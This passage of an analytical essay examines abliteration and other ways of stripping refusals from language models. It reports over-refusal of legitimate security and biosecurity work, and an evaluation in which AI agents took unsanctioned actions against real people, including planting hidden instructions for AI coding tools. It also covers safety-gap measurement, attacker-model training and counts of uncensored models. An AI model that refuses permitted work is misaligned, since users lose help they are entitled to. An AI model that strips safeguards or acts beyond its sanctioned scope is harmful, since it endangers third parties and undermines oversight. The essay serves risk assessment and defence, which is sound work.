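These side effects may come from sloppy editing, and some evidence supports this. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the maker of Fafuła's edited models calling another of their models "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation". A related post, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, reports that this crude edit lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 5.75 to 6.87 points, while a careful edit of a different model lowered them by roughly 1 to 1.4. In Young's comparison, changes in school arithmetic scores ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 percentage points, and both extremes came from editing the same model in different ways.

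So the way someone makes the edit clearly matters, but even a method designed to keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts as close as possible to the original's can do a lot of damage. One such method produced the version that lost 18.81 points. Young made each version only once, so another attempt might have gone better.

*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* describes careful edits to remove refusals from several models. One of the edited models was checked by the usual standard, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers to ordinary prompts and the original's. The divergence was 0.034, which would normally count as a clean edit. The original and edited versions of three models then each answered 790 questions that have a popular but false answer. The share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% in a Qwen model and from 42.2% to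 47.7% in a Llama model, but barely changed in a Gemma model (31.5% to 30.8%).

This is weak evidence. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post, the author edited each model only once, and the language models that judged the answers agreed only moderately with human labels. But the design suits the question, and two of the three models got worse after a careful edit. Careful editing probably reduces the side effects, but the usual check can't show that it eliminates them, because the check uses ordinary prompts and the damage may appear on other kinds of prompts.

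Removing refusals by further training can also change other behaviour. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues note in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that training a model on a few examples often changes unrelated behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* summarises an extreme case, in which a model trained on bad advice about one narrow topic became malicious on unrelated ones. If the psychologist finds a lot of hostility in a model trained on malicious material, she has to rule out the training as the cause.

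### Why an edited model does not show what the original "really thinks"

If a model's answer changes after its refusals are removed, the new answer isn't necessarily an opinion that refusal training had suppressed. In Ko's pilot, the edited Bolt switched to yes when asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Ko initially thought refusal training might have suppressed a pro-Beijing opinion, but the full experiment didn't support this. The original model was almost evenly split between yes and no on that phrasing, and the edit made it more likely to say yes in general. On two other phrasings, the original's probability of yes was well under 0.1.

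Fafuła's experiment is also a problem for the lid theory. His original models answered every question, so they had no withheld bets to release, but the edit changed their bets anyway. The truthfulness experiment also included a simple classifier, trained to tell true statements from false ones using the Qwen model's internal activity. The classifier was right 87.3% of the time before the edit and 86.7% after, while the rate at which the model itself chose the true answer over the false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. If what a model "really thinks" means what its internal activity encodes, the edited model's answers were a slightly worse guide to it than the original's.

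*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the best evidence for the lid theory. On some trials, the researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a Gemma model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The original model answered yes on 10.8% of these trials and never on trials without an injection. The abliterated copy answered yes on 63.8% of the trials with an injection, but also on 7.3% of those without. Other models showed similar results. The researchers suggest that assistant training suppresses correct reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts.

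Their numbers fit that explanation. Under the standard model of signal detection, an observer as sensitive as the edited copy but cautious enough to say yes on only 10.8% of injected trials would give a false alarm about once in a thousand trials, which is hard to distinguish from never. The edit could therefore have lowered the threshold for saying yes without improving detection. Still, the model couldn't detect injections before its assistant training, since the base model reported them about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

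The researchers could interpret the extra reports because they knew which trials had injections. Nobody has a similar record for a model's opinion of Taiwan. Himelstein and colleagues' observations inside a refusing model suggest that an edited model's answer may sometimes match a preference it had before the edit. But Ko raised the edited Qwen's score to between 0.93 and 0.97 with four sentences of instructions stating Taiwan's position, and expects that the opposite instructions would work as well. When an answer changes with the characters, the wording and a short instruction, researchers should report it as the model's behavior under those conditions.

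### A validation procedure

The psychologist should decide how much distortion she can tolerate before she runs the study. If she expects people to retaliate 20 points more often against deliberate harm than against accidents, she might accept an error of up to 5 points in either direction. If she sets the limit after seeing the results, she will be tempted to choose one that lets the study continue.

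As a control, a researcher needs the exact model that the edited version was made from, run with the same numerical precision, settings and prompts. In Fafuła's pilot, the two versions had been compressed in different ways, and he reported that the edit removed the model's doubt. With matched files, the edited Gemma was slightly less confident than the original. He then found that one edited model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded the whole run and collected the data again. Comparing the text each model receives, token by token, would catch this template error. If the researcher can't get the matching original or remove the other differences, she should stop, because she couldn't attribute a change to the edit.

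**A control task that draws no refusals.** The task should look like her study, with mild scenes in place of cruel ones, the same scale for the answers and the same two conditions. It should also require judgement. In *OptimismBench*, the bias disappeared when the text stated the probability, since every model just repeated it. She should add a test of any general ability that her scenes depend on, such as arithmetic if the characters have to weigh up losses. (A security tester would need security tasks here.)

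She then calculates the distortion from the formula above. If she records whether each character retaliates, with *n* independent answers from each model in each condition, the 95% margin of error is at most about 2/√*n*. A margin of 5 points takes about 1,600 answers in each of the four groups, and she needs a smaller margin to show that the distortion stays within 5 points. Repeated answers to one scene are not independent, so she also needs many scenes. If the interval still extends past her limit after she has run all the trials she can, she should stop. A small trial will usually find no statistically significant difference, so that result is not enough to show that the distortion is within her limit.

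Passing this test doesn't show that the edit changed nothing besides the refusals in scenes the original model refused, because the original gave no answers there to compare with. The remaining checks cover those scenes.

She should run the refused scenes on at least two edited copies of the same original, made by different methods, and preferably also on a model that never learned to refuse. Neither Fafuła nor Ko made this comparison. Fafuła's edited models came from one maker, and Ko's were made by two methods but from two different originals. If deliberate harm increases retaliation in one copy and reduces it in another, she should stop, because the result depends on who made the edit. Matching results are only mildly reassuring, because the copies may share a bias.

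Human raters who don't know which version or condition an answer came from should read a sample from each and mark whether the model answered, whether it stayed in character, and whether the automatic scoring recorded its behavior correctly. Raters are needed because automatic methods can disagree widely. In Young's check of 900 replies to harmful prompts, a keyword search counted 72.2% as answers and a trained classifier counted 95.7%. Ko prepared 324 answers for blind human coding, but nobody has coded them yet. The psychologist should stop if the raters can't agree on what the answers mean, or if the scoring errors fall mostly in one condition. Errors concentrated in one condition bias the comparison, as selective refusals did in Bose's experiment.

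**Comparison with human data.** Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against human responses in every new application. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) provides a workable method and applies it to 12 human studies and 45 hypotheses. The method assigns as many simulated participants to each condition as the original study had, recalculates the study's statistics and compares them with the published human results. She can do the same with her human answers to the refused scenes, as long as she didn't use those answers to tune the prompt.

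Asking a model what people would do is no substitute for testing how it simulates them. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found that simulations failed to reproduce human outcomes that the models had predicted, and that putting a model's own prediction into its instructions didn't help.

If, on the scenes the original model refused, the edited model's result differs from the human result by more than the researcher's limit, she should stop using it as a stand-in for people. She could still publish her findings as facts about that edited model, provided it passed the other checks and she identifies the exact version.

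## Deciding whether an adversarial test needs one

A security tester doesn't need a model's answers to resemble a person's, so she can skip the comparison with human data that the psychologist has to make. Whether she needs a model without refusals depends on her goal. She may want to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, produce hostile inputs to test another system, or get help with authorised security work that ordinary models decline. She may also want to give defence builders a standard attack to test every defence against. An ordinary model is enough for more of this work than Young's argument suggests.

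### Measuring what a model could do if its safeguards failed

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. Ordinary tests understate this if the model refuses to attempt the tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for attack and defence, a run on one set of hacking challenges stops at the first refusal the software detects and normally counts as a failure.

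The tester can calculate how much refusals could be lowering a model's score. Suppose the model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and refuses in 3. If removing the refusals changed nothing else, it could succeed in 43 at most, so the tester can report a range of 40% to 43% and keep using the ordinary model. If it refuses in 50, the range is 40% to 90%, and she needs a version that will attempt the tasks.

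The safety gap is the difference between what a model does with its safeguards in place and what it can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured it for Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A direct measurement would put realistic requests for dangerous help to each model and compare the replies with experts' answers. The team knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk, so they multiplied two numbers that are easier to get:

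effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model gets right. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 283 openly hostile questions about biological weapons that the model agrees to answer. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance for the model without safeguards, minus accuracy times compliance for the original model.

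Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% in the original models and reached 95% in the modified ones. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed under 0.05 for all the originals except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied much more often than the others. Without safeguards, the product grew with size. At 95% compliance, it would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the originals would have missed this growth almost entirely. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

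The raw scores understate how much more the larger models know, because each question has four possible answers and a model that knows nothing will get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. After a correction for guessing, the smallest model knew about 40% of the answers and the largest about 80%.

The product is only a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model may pass a multiple-choice test in biology and still give a useless answer to an open-ended request, so the product would overstate the danger. (The next section covers whether such answers give an attacker real help.) Some of the modified models also did 10 to 30 percentage points worse when writing answers to harmless trivia questions, with no matching loss of multiple-choice accuracy. Only the compliance figure requires a modified copy without refusals, since the tester can get the accuracy figure from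 the original model.

An attacker with money can do more than remove refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the open-weight model that Bose later tested, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how much more such an attacker could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

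OpenAI used four of its own biology tests. The ordinary gpt-oss refused many questions on only one of them, and it scored zero on that test. After the biology training, the model beat the human experts on the same test, but it still did worse than them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with a helpful-only version of o3, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models (models whose weights the developer keeps private). The o3 version represented what an attacker could get by tricking a closed model. The trained gpt-oss beat it by one point on one biology test and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the trained gpt-oss was about level with o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

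OpenAI had rated o3 below its high-risk threshold, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss, though not the specially trained versions. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them. Both gpt-oss and o3 are now well behind the best models, but the procedure would work on a newer model.

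Part of the improvement in biology came from the extra training, so a tester who only removes refusals will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Outsiders can't change a closed model's weights, so the natural choice for testing one is a helpful-only version from the developer. Developers still use helpful-only versions for this purpose, as Anthropic did in the biological-risk tests from the first section.

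### Producing hostile inputs

Young argues that ordinary models refuse to write the attacks that testers need, but Dombrowski and colleagues got 1,111 hostile questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks from an ordinary open-weight model. They used a second model to remove any question it classed as safe. They published the questions without answers because the answers are the dangerous part.

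Training a filter that screens what users type requires examples of hostile requests, which an ordinary model can often supply. A filter that screens what a model writes also needs examples of harmful answers, and ordinary models refuse to write many of those. A helpful-only model can write them, but its developer can generate the answers once and share those with the filter's builders instead of the model.

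Some researchers train a model specifically to attack. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model tries to steer a conversation, such as one about fixing a software bug, towards help that the defending model should refuse. Each attack is scored by how close the defender comes to giving the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker learns to raise that score while the defender learns to lower it. An attack doesn't count if it already contains the forbidden material and only requests something like a translation, or if no real user would plausibly write it. The attacker therefore only has to get the defender to explain how to do the harmful thing, which doesn't require having that knowledge itself. Its owner still has to guard it closely, because it has learned to produce attacks that work against a current model.

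A tester with fewer resources can ask an ordinary model for the attacks and count the refusals for each kind. Suppose she is testing an email assistant, and the model writes every kind of attack except fake invoices. She would then have no evidence about how the assistant handles fake invoices, and might wrongly conclude that it handles them safely. If only a few attacks are missing, she can write them herself.

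### Authorised security work that ordinary models decline

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face found that leading commercial models refused to help with critical parts of its defence, and it switched to self-hosted open-weight models.

Studies disagree widely about how often models refuse security tasks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an authorised cyber defence competition. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one that its developer had trained with an emphasis on safety. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. By contrast, *A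 New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that six of eight models refused offensive security tasks 5% of the time or less, and three of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused.

Saebo and colleagues tested ten newer models on 430 known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they gave the models three jobs: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that uses the flaw to, for example, take over the machine. Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would advance a real attack. Saebo and colleagues counted the explanations and the 157 lower-rated proofs of concept as safe, and the rest as risky. The experts often differed on the exact rating, but pairs of their ratings fell on the same side of that line 82% of the time.

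Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit. As a result, they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from a provider's filter or an automatic switch to another model, and 28 came from the model itself. The test stopped as soon as a filter intervened, so it can't show what the model would have done without the filter. But Claude Opus 4.8 had processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before its filter stopped it, which suggests that its own training had often allowed it to work on the task. A blocked run can still produce something dangerous, since in 12 runs across two models, the agent had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal.

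A tester should count filter blocks and the model's own refusals separately, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) does for biology. If a filter blocks her, removing the model's refusals won't help, and she has to ask the provider to relax the filter through a trusted-access programme.

She may not need to ask for a model without refusals. The three open-weight models in the study, all unmodified, refused 0, 5 and 10 of their 1,290 requests, and the 10 came from a filter run by the company serving the model. Removing refusals from models like these would change almost nothing. They completed 62% to 68% of the safe work, more than any closed model, partly because a refusal counts as a failure. They also completed 59% to 64% of the risky work.

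Telling a model that the work is authorised does not reliably prevent refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that alarming words still had an effect when the request said the work was authorised. In a smaller test by Saebo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests when the user gave no explanation. When the user gave one, it accepted between 37.0% and 50.7%, with the lowest rate when the user mentioned a lab assignment. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the explanations mostly increased help with risky requests.

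Refusals can also severely limit a defensive tool without stopping it completely. *BioFirewall* (2026) tests the screening of genetic designs for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 18 of the benign sequences and 71 of the toxin stand-ins, so it could have flagged at most 29 of the 100 stand-ins. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, refused none. A tester with this problem should therefore check whether a model like that is accurate enough before looking for one without refusals.

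### Whether modified models do the work better

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four official models with modified copies that other people had made to refuse less. Each model worked as an agent and attempted 30 small tasks five times each. The tasks included finding a flaw in a piece of code and confirming that a repair had worked. They also scored each run from 0 to 5 on how well it connected its conclusions to the actual code.

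| Model | Runs solved, original | Runs solved, modified | Evidence score, original | Evidence score, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The modified copy of the larger Gemma named the relevant part of the code about twice as often as the original. Neither version refused anything, so the gain can't have come from fewer refusals. Both modified Gemmas also did much better on ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security. Someone who tested only Gemma could mistake these gains for evidence that safety training had been holding back its security work. The modified Llama failed mainly because it could no longer use the agent's tools properly.

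David and Gervais set four conditions for blaming a gap on safety training, one of which was that ordinary coding should show no comparable gap. The Gemma results didn't meet that condition. The researchers also warn that the modified copies are not clean counterfactuals, because whoever made them may have changed more than refusals. Neither version of either Gemma solved any of the hardest tasks, which involved triggering a flaw or verifying a repair.

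In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also found that outright refusal was not the main difference on most tasks. Their original Gemma was often better at detecting and classifying vulnerabilities when the request used neutral wording. When the models repaired Java programs, 32.8% of the modified copy's patches compiled, compared with 9.0% of the original's. A patch that compiles may still leave the vulnerability open, so the modified copy did not necessarily fix three times as many flaws. Given what David and Gervais found with Gemma on ordinary code, the improvement may also have little to do with security.

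*Ablating Safety* (2026), by the same two researchers, measured how suppressing refusals affects a model's behaviour outside the authorised work. It tested three small Qwen models, none larger than 3 billion parameters. One method of suppressing refusals raised their average score on security tasks from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model also received ten plainly harmful requests, and the same method raised the rate of compliance from 0.10 (3 of 30 answers) to 0.47 (14 of 30). The test was small, and the gain of 0.04 on 30 security prompts may be noise.

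Another way of suppressing refusals reached a score of 0.51 with no increase in harmful compliance, so the side effect isn't inevitable. Training the models on examples of authorised security work helped far more than either method, raising the score to 0.87, with harmful compliance at 0.13. The training examples probably resembled the test, which would inflate the gain, but lack of skill seems to have limited these models more than refusals did. A tester whose small model is unhelpful would do better to try a more capable model before a less restricted one.

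### Giving defences a fixed target

A defence can look strong because nobody has attacked it properly. In image recognition, standard attacks gave researchers a common test and encouraged them to build sturdier models. In their summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues hope that standard attacks will do the same for open-weight models.

Some researchers are building models that resist the removal of refusals. *INSEP* (2026), for example, proposes a defence against abliteration. Testing such a defence means trying to remove the refusals, and an ordinary model can't substitute for that attempt. The tester ends up with a model without refusals only if the defence fails, and she can then report the result and delete the weights. Other teams can compare their scores with hers without having her copy of the model.

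Passing a standard attack is only a minimum requirement, because a developer can tune a defence to beat that particular attack. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that later work broke defences that had looked resistant to tampering, and that small differences in an attack can decide whether it succeeds.

Some defences limit what a model knows instead of what it will say, and refusals interfere with testing them because a refusal can look like ignorance. OpenAI, for example, had reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training text. To find out whether this had made the model less capable in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but about twice as much biology in its training text. They first trained both models to stop refusing. The two then did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had made little difference. A developer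 testing this kind of defence needs helpful-only versions, but outsiders can understand the result without copies of them.

### The danger of the test itself

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

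In the worst incident, according to Scientific American, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get the real maintainer of a software project to accept code, which the maintainer rejected. Agents also sent people malicious files, planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. In its technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm, but that it can't tell how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

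AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also switched off both companies' classifiers. This didn't remove the refusals the models had learned in training, which they still had, like Mythos 5.1 in the first section.

Those refusals probably did little to prevent the incident because nobody had asked the agents to attack a real person. AISI had given them a legitimate challenge, and the harmful steps came up as they worked on it. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's refusals to contain an agent, even if she leaves them in place. The incident also doesn't show whether agents without refusals would have done worse.

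Isolation would have kept these actions away from real people. Saebo and colleagues ran their agents and copies of the software under attack on a network with no internet access. David and Gervais also kept their tasks local, which was sensible because one of the modified Gemmas took at least one unsafe action in 5.3% of its runs. If a test needs the internet, the tester can restrict it to a short list of addresses, have someone watch who can stop a run, and clear files and accounts between runs. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then agents had acted in 10 runs.

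The table lists the least permissive model that serves each purpose. It omits ready-made abliterated models from hosting sites because, for each purpose, the tester can use either a less permissive model or a copy whose history she knows.

| Purpose | Least permissive model that serves it | Containment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure abilities on tasks the model rarely refuses | The ordinary model, with a range that allows for its refusals | No internet access for agents |
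| Measure a closed model's abilities on tasks it often refuses | A helpful-only version from the developer | Vetted testers only; no internet access for agents |
| Measure an open-weight model's safety gap or worst case | The original for accuracy; a private modified copy for compliance or the worst case | Weights stay on secure machines and out of any publication |
| Produce hostile inputs | An ordinary model, with people writing what it refuses | Secure storage; use only on systems the tester has permission to attack |
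| Produce harmful answers to train a filter | A helpful-only model that its developer uses to record the answers | Filter builders get the recordings under restricted access, without the model |
| Do authorised security work | An ordinary model that accepts the task, or a commercial one with its filter relaxed | Isolated copies of the target; a person approves any action on a live system |
| Test a defence against the removal of refusals | The defended model, which the tester attacks herself | Secure machines; she publishes the scores and deletes any weights that lose their refusals |

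## Estimating how much misuse a release would add

A researcher who has a model without refusals may want to publish it so that others can repeat her work. Some people might misuse it, but they can already misuse search engines, ordinary chatbots and modified models that others have put online. Her release adds to the danger of misuse only to the extent that it lets people do more harm than they could with those tools. This extra harm is the added misuse risk, which researchers often call marginal risk.

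### What to compare

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating how much misuse a release would add. The paper covers open-weight models in general, but the steps also work for a copy modified to remove refusals.

The researcher starts by naming a threat specific enough to estimate, such as fraudsters using her model to write emails that impersonate a victim's bank. She then works out how much of this fraud happens without her model, and how much gets past existing defences, such as spam filters and banks that hold suspicious payments. Next she looks for evidence that her model would increase the harm that gets through. She also considers how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by training their filters on emails the model writes. Finally, she states her assumptions and how unsure she is of each. Kapoor and colleagues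 applied these steps to published studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much open-weight models added.

For a single threat, the estimate comes down to a short formula:

added harm = *A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

*A* is the number of people who would attempt the harm with the released model, and *p*₁ is their chance of succeeding with it. *p*₀ is their chance of succeeding with the best alternative they could get, and *h* is the harm from one success. Defences lower both probabilities. For someone who would not have tried without the release, *p*₀ is zero.

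People who disagree about a release often disagree about *p*₀. An attacker who can't get the researcher's copy could search the web, lie to an ordinary model about his purpose, or download someone else's modified model. He could also modify one himself, which takes minutes for a small model, according to CBS News. The researcher has to compare her copy with whichever of these would help him most.

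### How many models are already available

Published counts of models without refusals on Hugging Face range from 3,471 to more than 29,000, mainly because the people counting used different definitions.

| Source | When counted | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models that software classed as uncensored, including some base models and many compressed copies |
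| 10a Labs | Published 2026 | 3,471 | Original uncensored models |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |
| Tech Against Terrorism, via CBS News | Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards |

A repository is a folder on the hosting site. One model can appear in many repositories because people upload compressed copies that run on smaller computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, counted 11,598 models, of which 8,647 were compressed copies. Excluding those leaves about 2,950, which is close to 10a Labs' figure. If the same share applied to the 29,000 repositories, they would hold about 7,400 distinct models, but nobody has checked whether it does.

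The largest count also depends on how uploaders describe their models, and some may advertise a model as uncensored when it still refuses a lot. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, included models that never learned to refuse, such as the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, and only 548 of their 11,598 models were abliterated.

The number of abliterated models has grown quickly, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to NPR. The first abliterated copy of a new model now appears online in less than three days on average, down from more than 24 in 2024, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. An abliterated copy of one Alibaba model appeared within a day.

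None of these counts gives *p*₀ directly. An attacker uses one model at a time, so another thousand copies of a weak one barely change what he can do, while a single copy of a much stronger one might. The researcher should look for the most capable model that the people she worries about could already obtain and run. She can also expect it to remain available, because Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other hosting platforms. (Removal by hosts comes up in a later section.)

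### What people do with them

Lin and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to find out how people use uncensored models. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and trained a program on 2,436 models whose status they knew. The program classified the rest using each model's description, the models it was built from and its training data.

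Lin and colleagues then checked a sample by putting 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models that the program had classed as uncensored. These models replied without a recognisable refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for a group of censored models. The study's "uncensored" category therefore includes models that decline nearly a third of harmful requests.

Download counts overstate the demand for models without refusals. Of the 11,598 models, 25 had more than a million downloads each, but the most popular ones are mostly base models and general assistants that nobody had modified to remove refusals. The ten most downloaded account for about 85 million downloads, almost half of the roughly 179 million total implied by the average of 15,461 per model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone had nearly 20 million. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Downloads also overstate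 the number of people, since an automated system can fetch the same model many times.

Applications are better evidence of what people want. Lin and colleagues started with 853 web services that advertised uncensored chat and narrowed these to 188 likely cases. They could identify the models behind 65 of the services, and 52 of those used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Among these 52 services, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 general chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories. Some offered more than one.

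*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also found 229 software projects on GitHub that used uncensored models. It judged most of them benign and 14 malicious, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects it found as explicitly malicious, so the two groups evidently applied different standards or looked at different projects. The summary of *Consiglieres in the Shadow* mentions "hundreds of malicious applications", but its detailed results support 57 (43 web services and the 14 projects), most of them for adult role-play.

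Some of this use is still seriously harmful. One role-play service with over 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts about child sexual abuse. It has begun to remove them, but some users have tried to get around its rules. Producing that material doesn't take a very capable model, so a researcher can't assume that a copy is safe to publish just because it is small. However, many models that can produce it are already available.

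Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models, filtered the results and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications that used such models, and most of the other twelve gave advice on building one. The listings show that criminals know about the models, but 32 are too few to show widespread use, and a search like this would miss anyone who used a model privately.

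### Tests with a terrorist's questions

Tech Against Terrorism has published two rounds of tests on how models respond to people planning attacks. Several publications reported the July 2026 results, but they all describe the same pilot of 27 models. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes the October study as the second edition of the same benchmark, so the two rounds do not independently confirm each other. The organisation also has a stake in the results, because it wants governments to support tests like its own.

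Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) summarises a pilot in which models received almost 2,500 requests and refused 57% outright. About a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search easily finds, and some started with a refusal but then gave the content anyway. Two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the group had listed. Each test was a single question in English, so a persistent user would probably get more help than these figures suggest.

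The pilot compared the answers with web searches, but an estimate of added risk also requires comparing them with an attacker's other alternatives, such as ordinary models. If an ordinary model would give the same help as an abliterated one, the abliterated one adds little risk, even if both are much more helpful than a search.

The October round included 627 requests, in three versions. According to Enter.co, one version openly declared a terrorist purpose, another presented the request as part of a covert operation, and in the third the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Tech Against Terrorism ranked 134 models. Two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed, and 81 failed. A model could fail by giving one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or by scoring below 90 out of 100, so failing doesn't mean a model would answer most such questions.

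The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models failed. At most 13 of the 81 failures were abliterated models, so at least 68 models that weren't abliterated also failed. An attacker without an abliterated model could therefore sometimes get what he wanted from an ordinary one.

In October, the models gave a usable response just under 2% of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist and 16.9% of the time when he claimed to be a safety researcher. These averages probably leave out the 13 abliterated models, which would have pushed the first figure well above 2% if they had answered nearly everything. Anyone can lie about who he is, so the researcher should compare her model with the 16.9% figure. Even that may be too low for someone who tries several models and rewords his questions. In the July pilot, presenting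 the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The lower rates in October don't show that models have become safer, since the two rounds used different models and questions.

Abliterated models answer far more often than this, but there is little evidence that terrorists have taken advantage of it. CBS News reports that, apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used such models. According to LBC, a self-identified Nazi removed a model's guardrails, turned it into that chatbot and charged $14.88 for it.

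This finding presumably concerns modified models, because Tech Against Terrorism also lists more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. One was the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the group behind the explosion had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. ChatGPT is an ordinary closed product, so cases like this show that plotters use AI, but not that they need models without refusals.

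Anecdotal evidence suggests that some individuals have tried uncensored models. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by NPR, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody appears to have confirmed the claim. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the models add little misuse, because a model run on someone's own computer sends no records to its developer and court cases come months or years after a plot.

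That lack of records also means a release can add risk even if the model's answers are no better than ChatGPT's. A company that runs a closed model can look for dangerous conversations and ban the user. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention extremism in their model safety documents, though neither defines it there. A plotter who switches to a private model avoids this monitoring, which raises his *p*₁.

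### Whether an answer helps anyone do harm

A model that agrees to do something may still do it badly. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured this with a programming task. They gave 70 safe programs to three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and told each model to introduce SQL injection, a well-known security flaw in which a program treats what a user types as part of a database command. They repeated this three times with the original models and three times with abliterated copies. When at least one of three automatic checkers flagged a result, two of the researchers checked it by hand.

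| Model size (parameters) | Type of program | Original refused | Original succeeded | Abliterated copy succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Short snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Longer web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Short snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Longer web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
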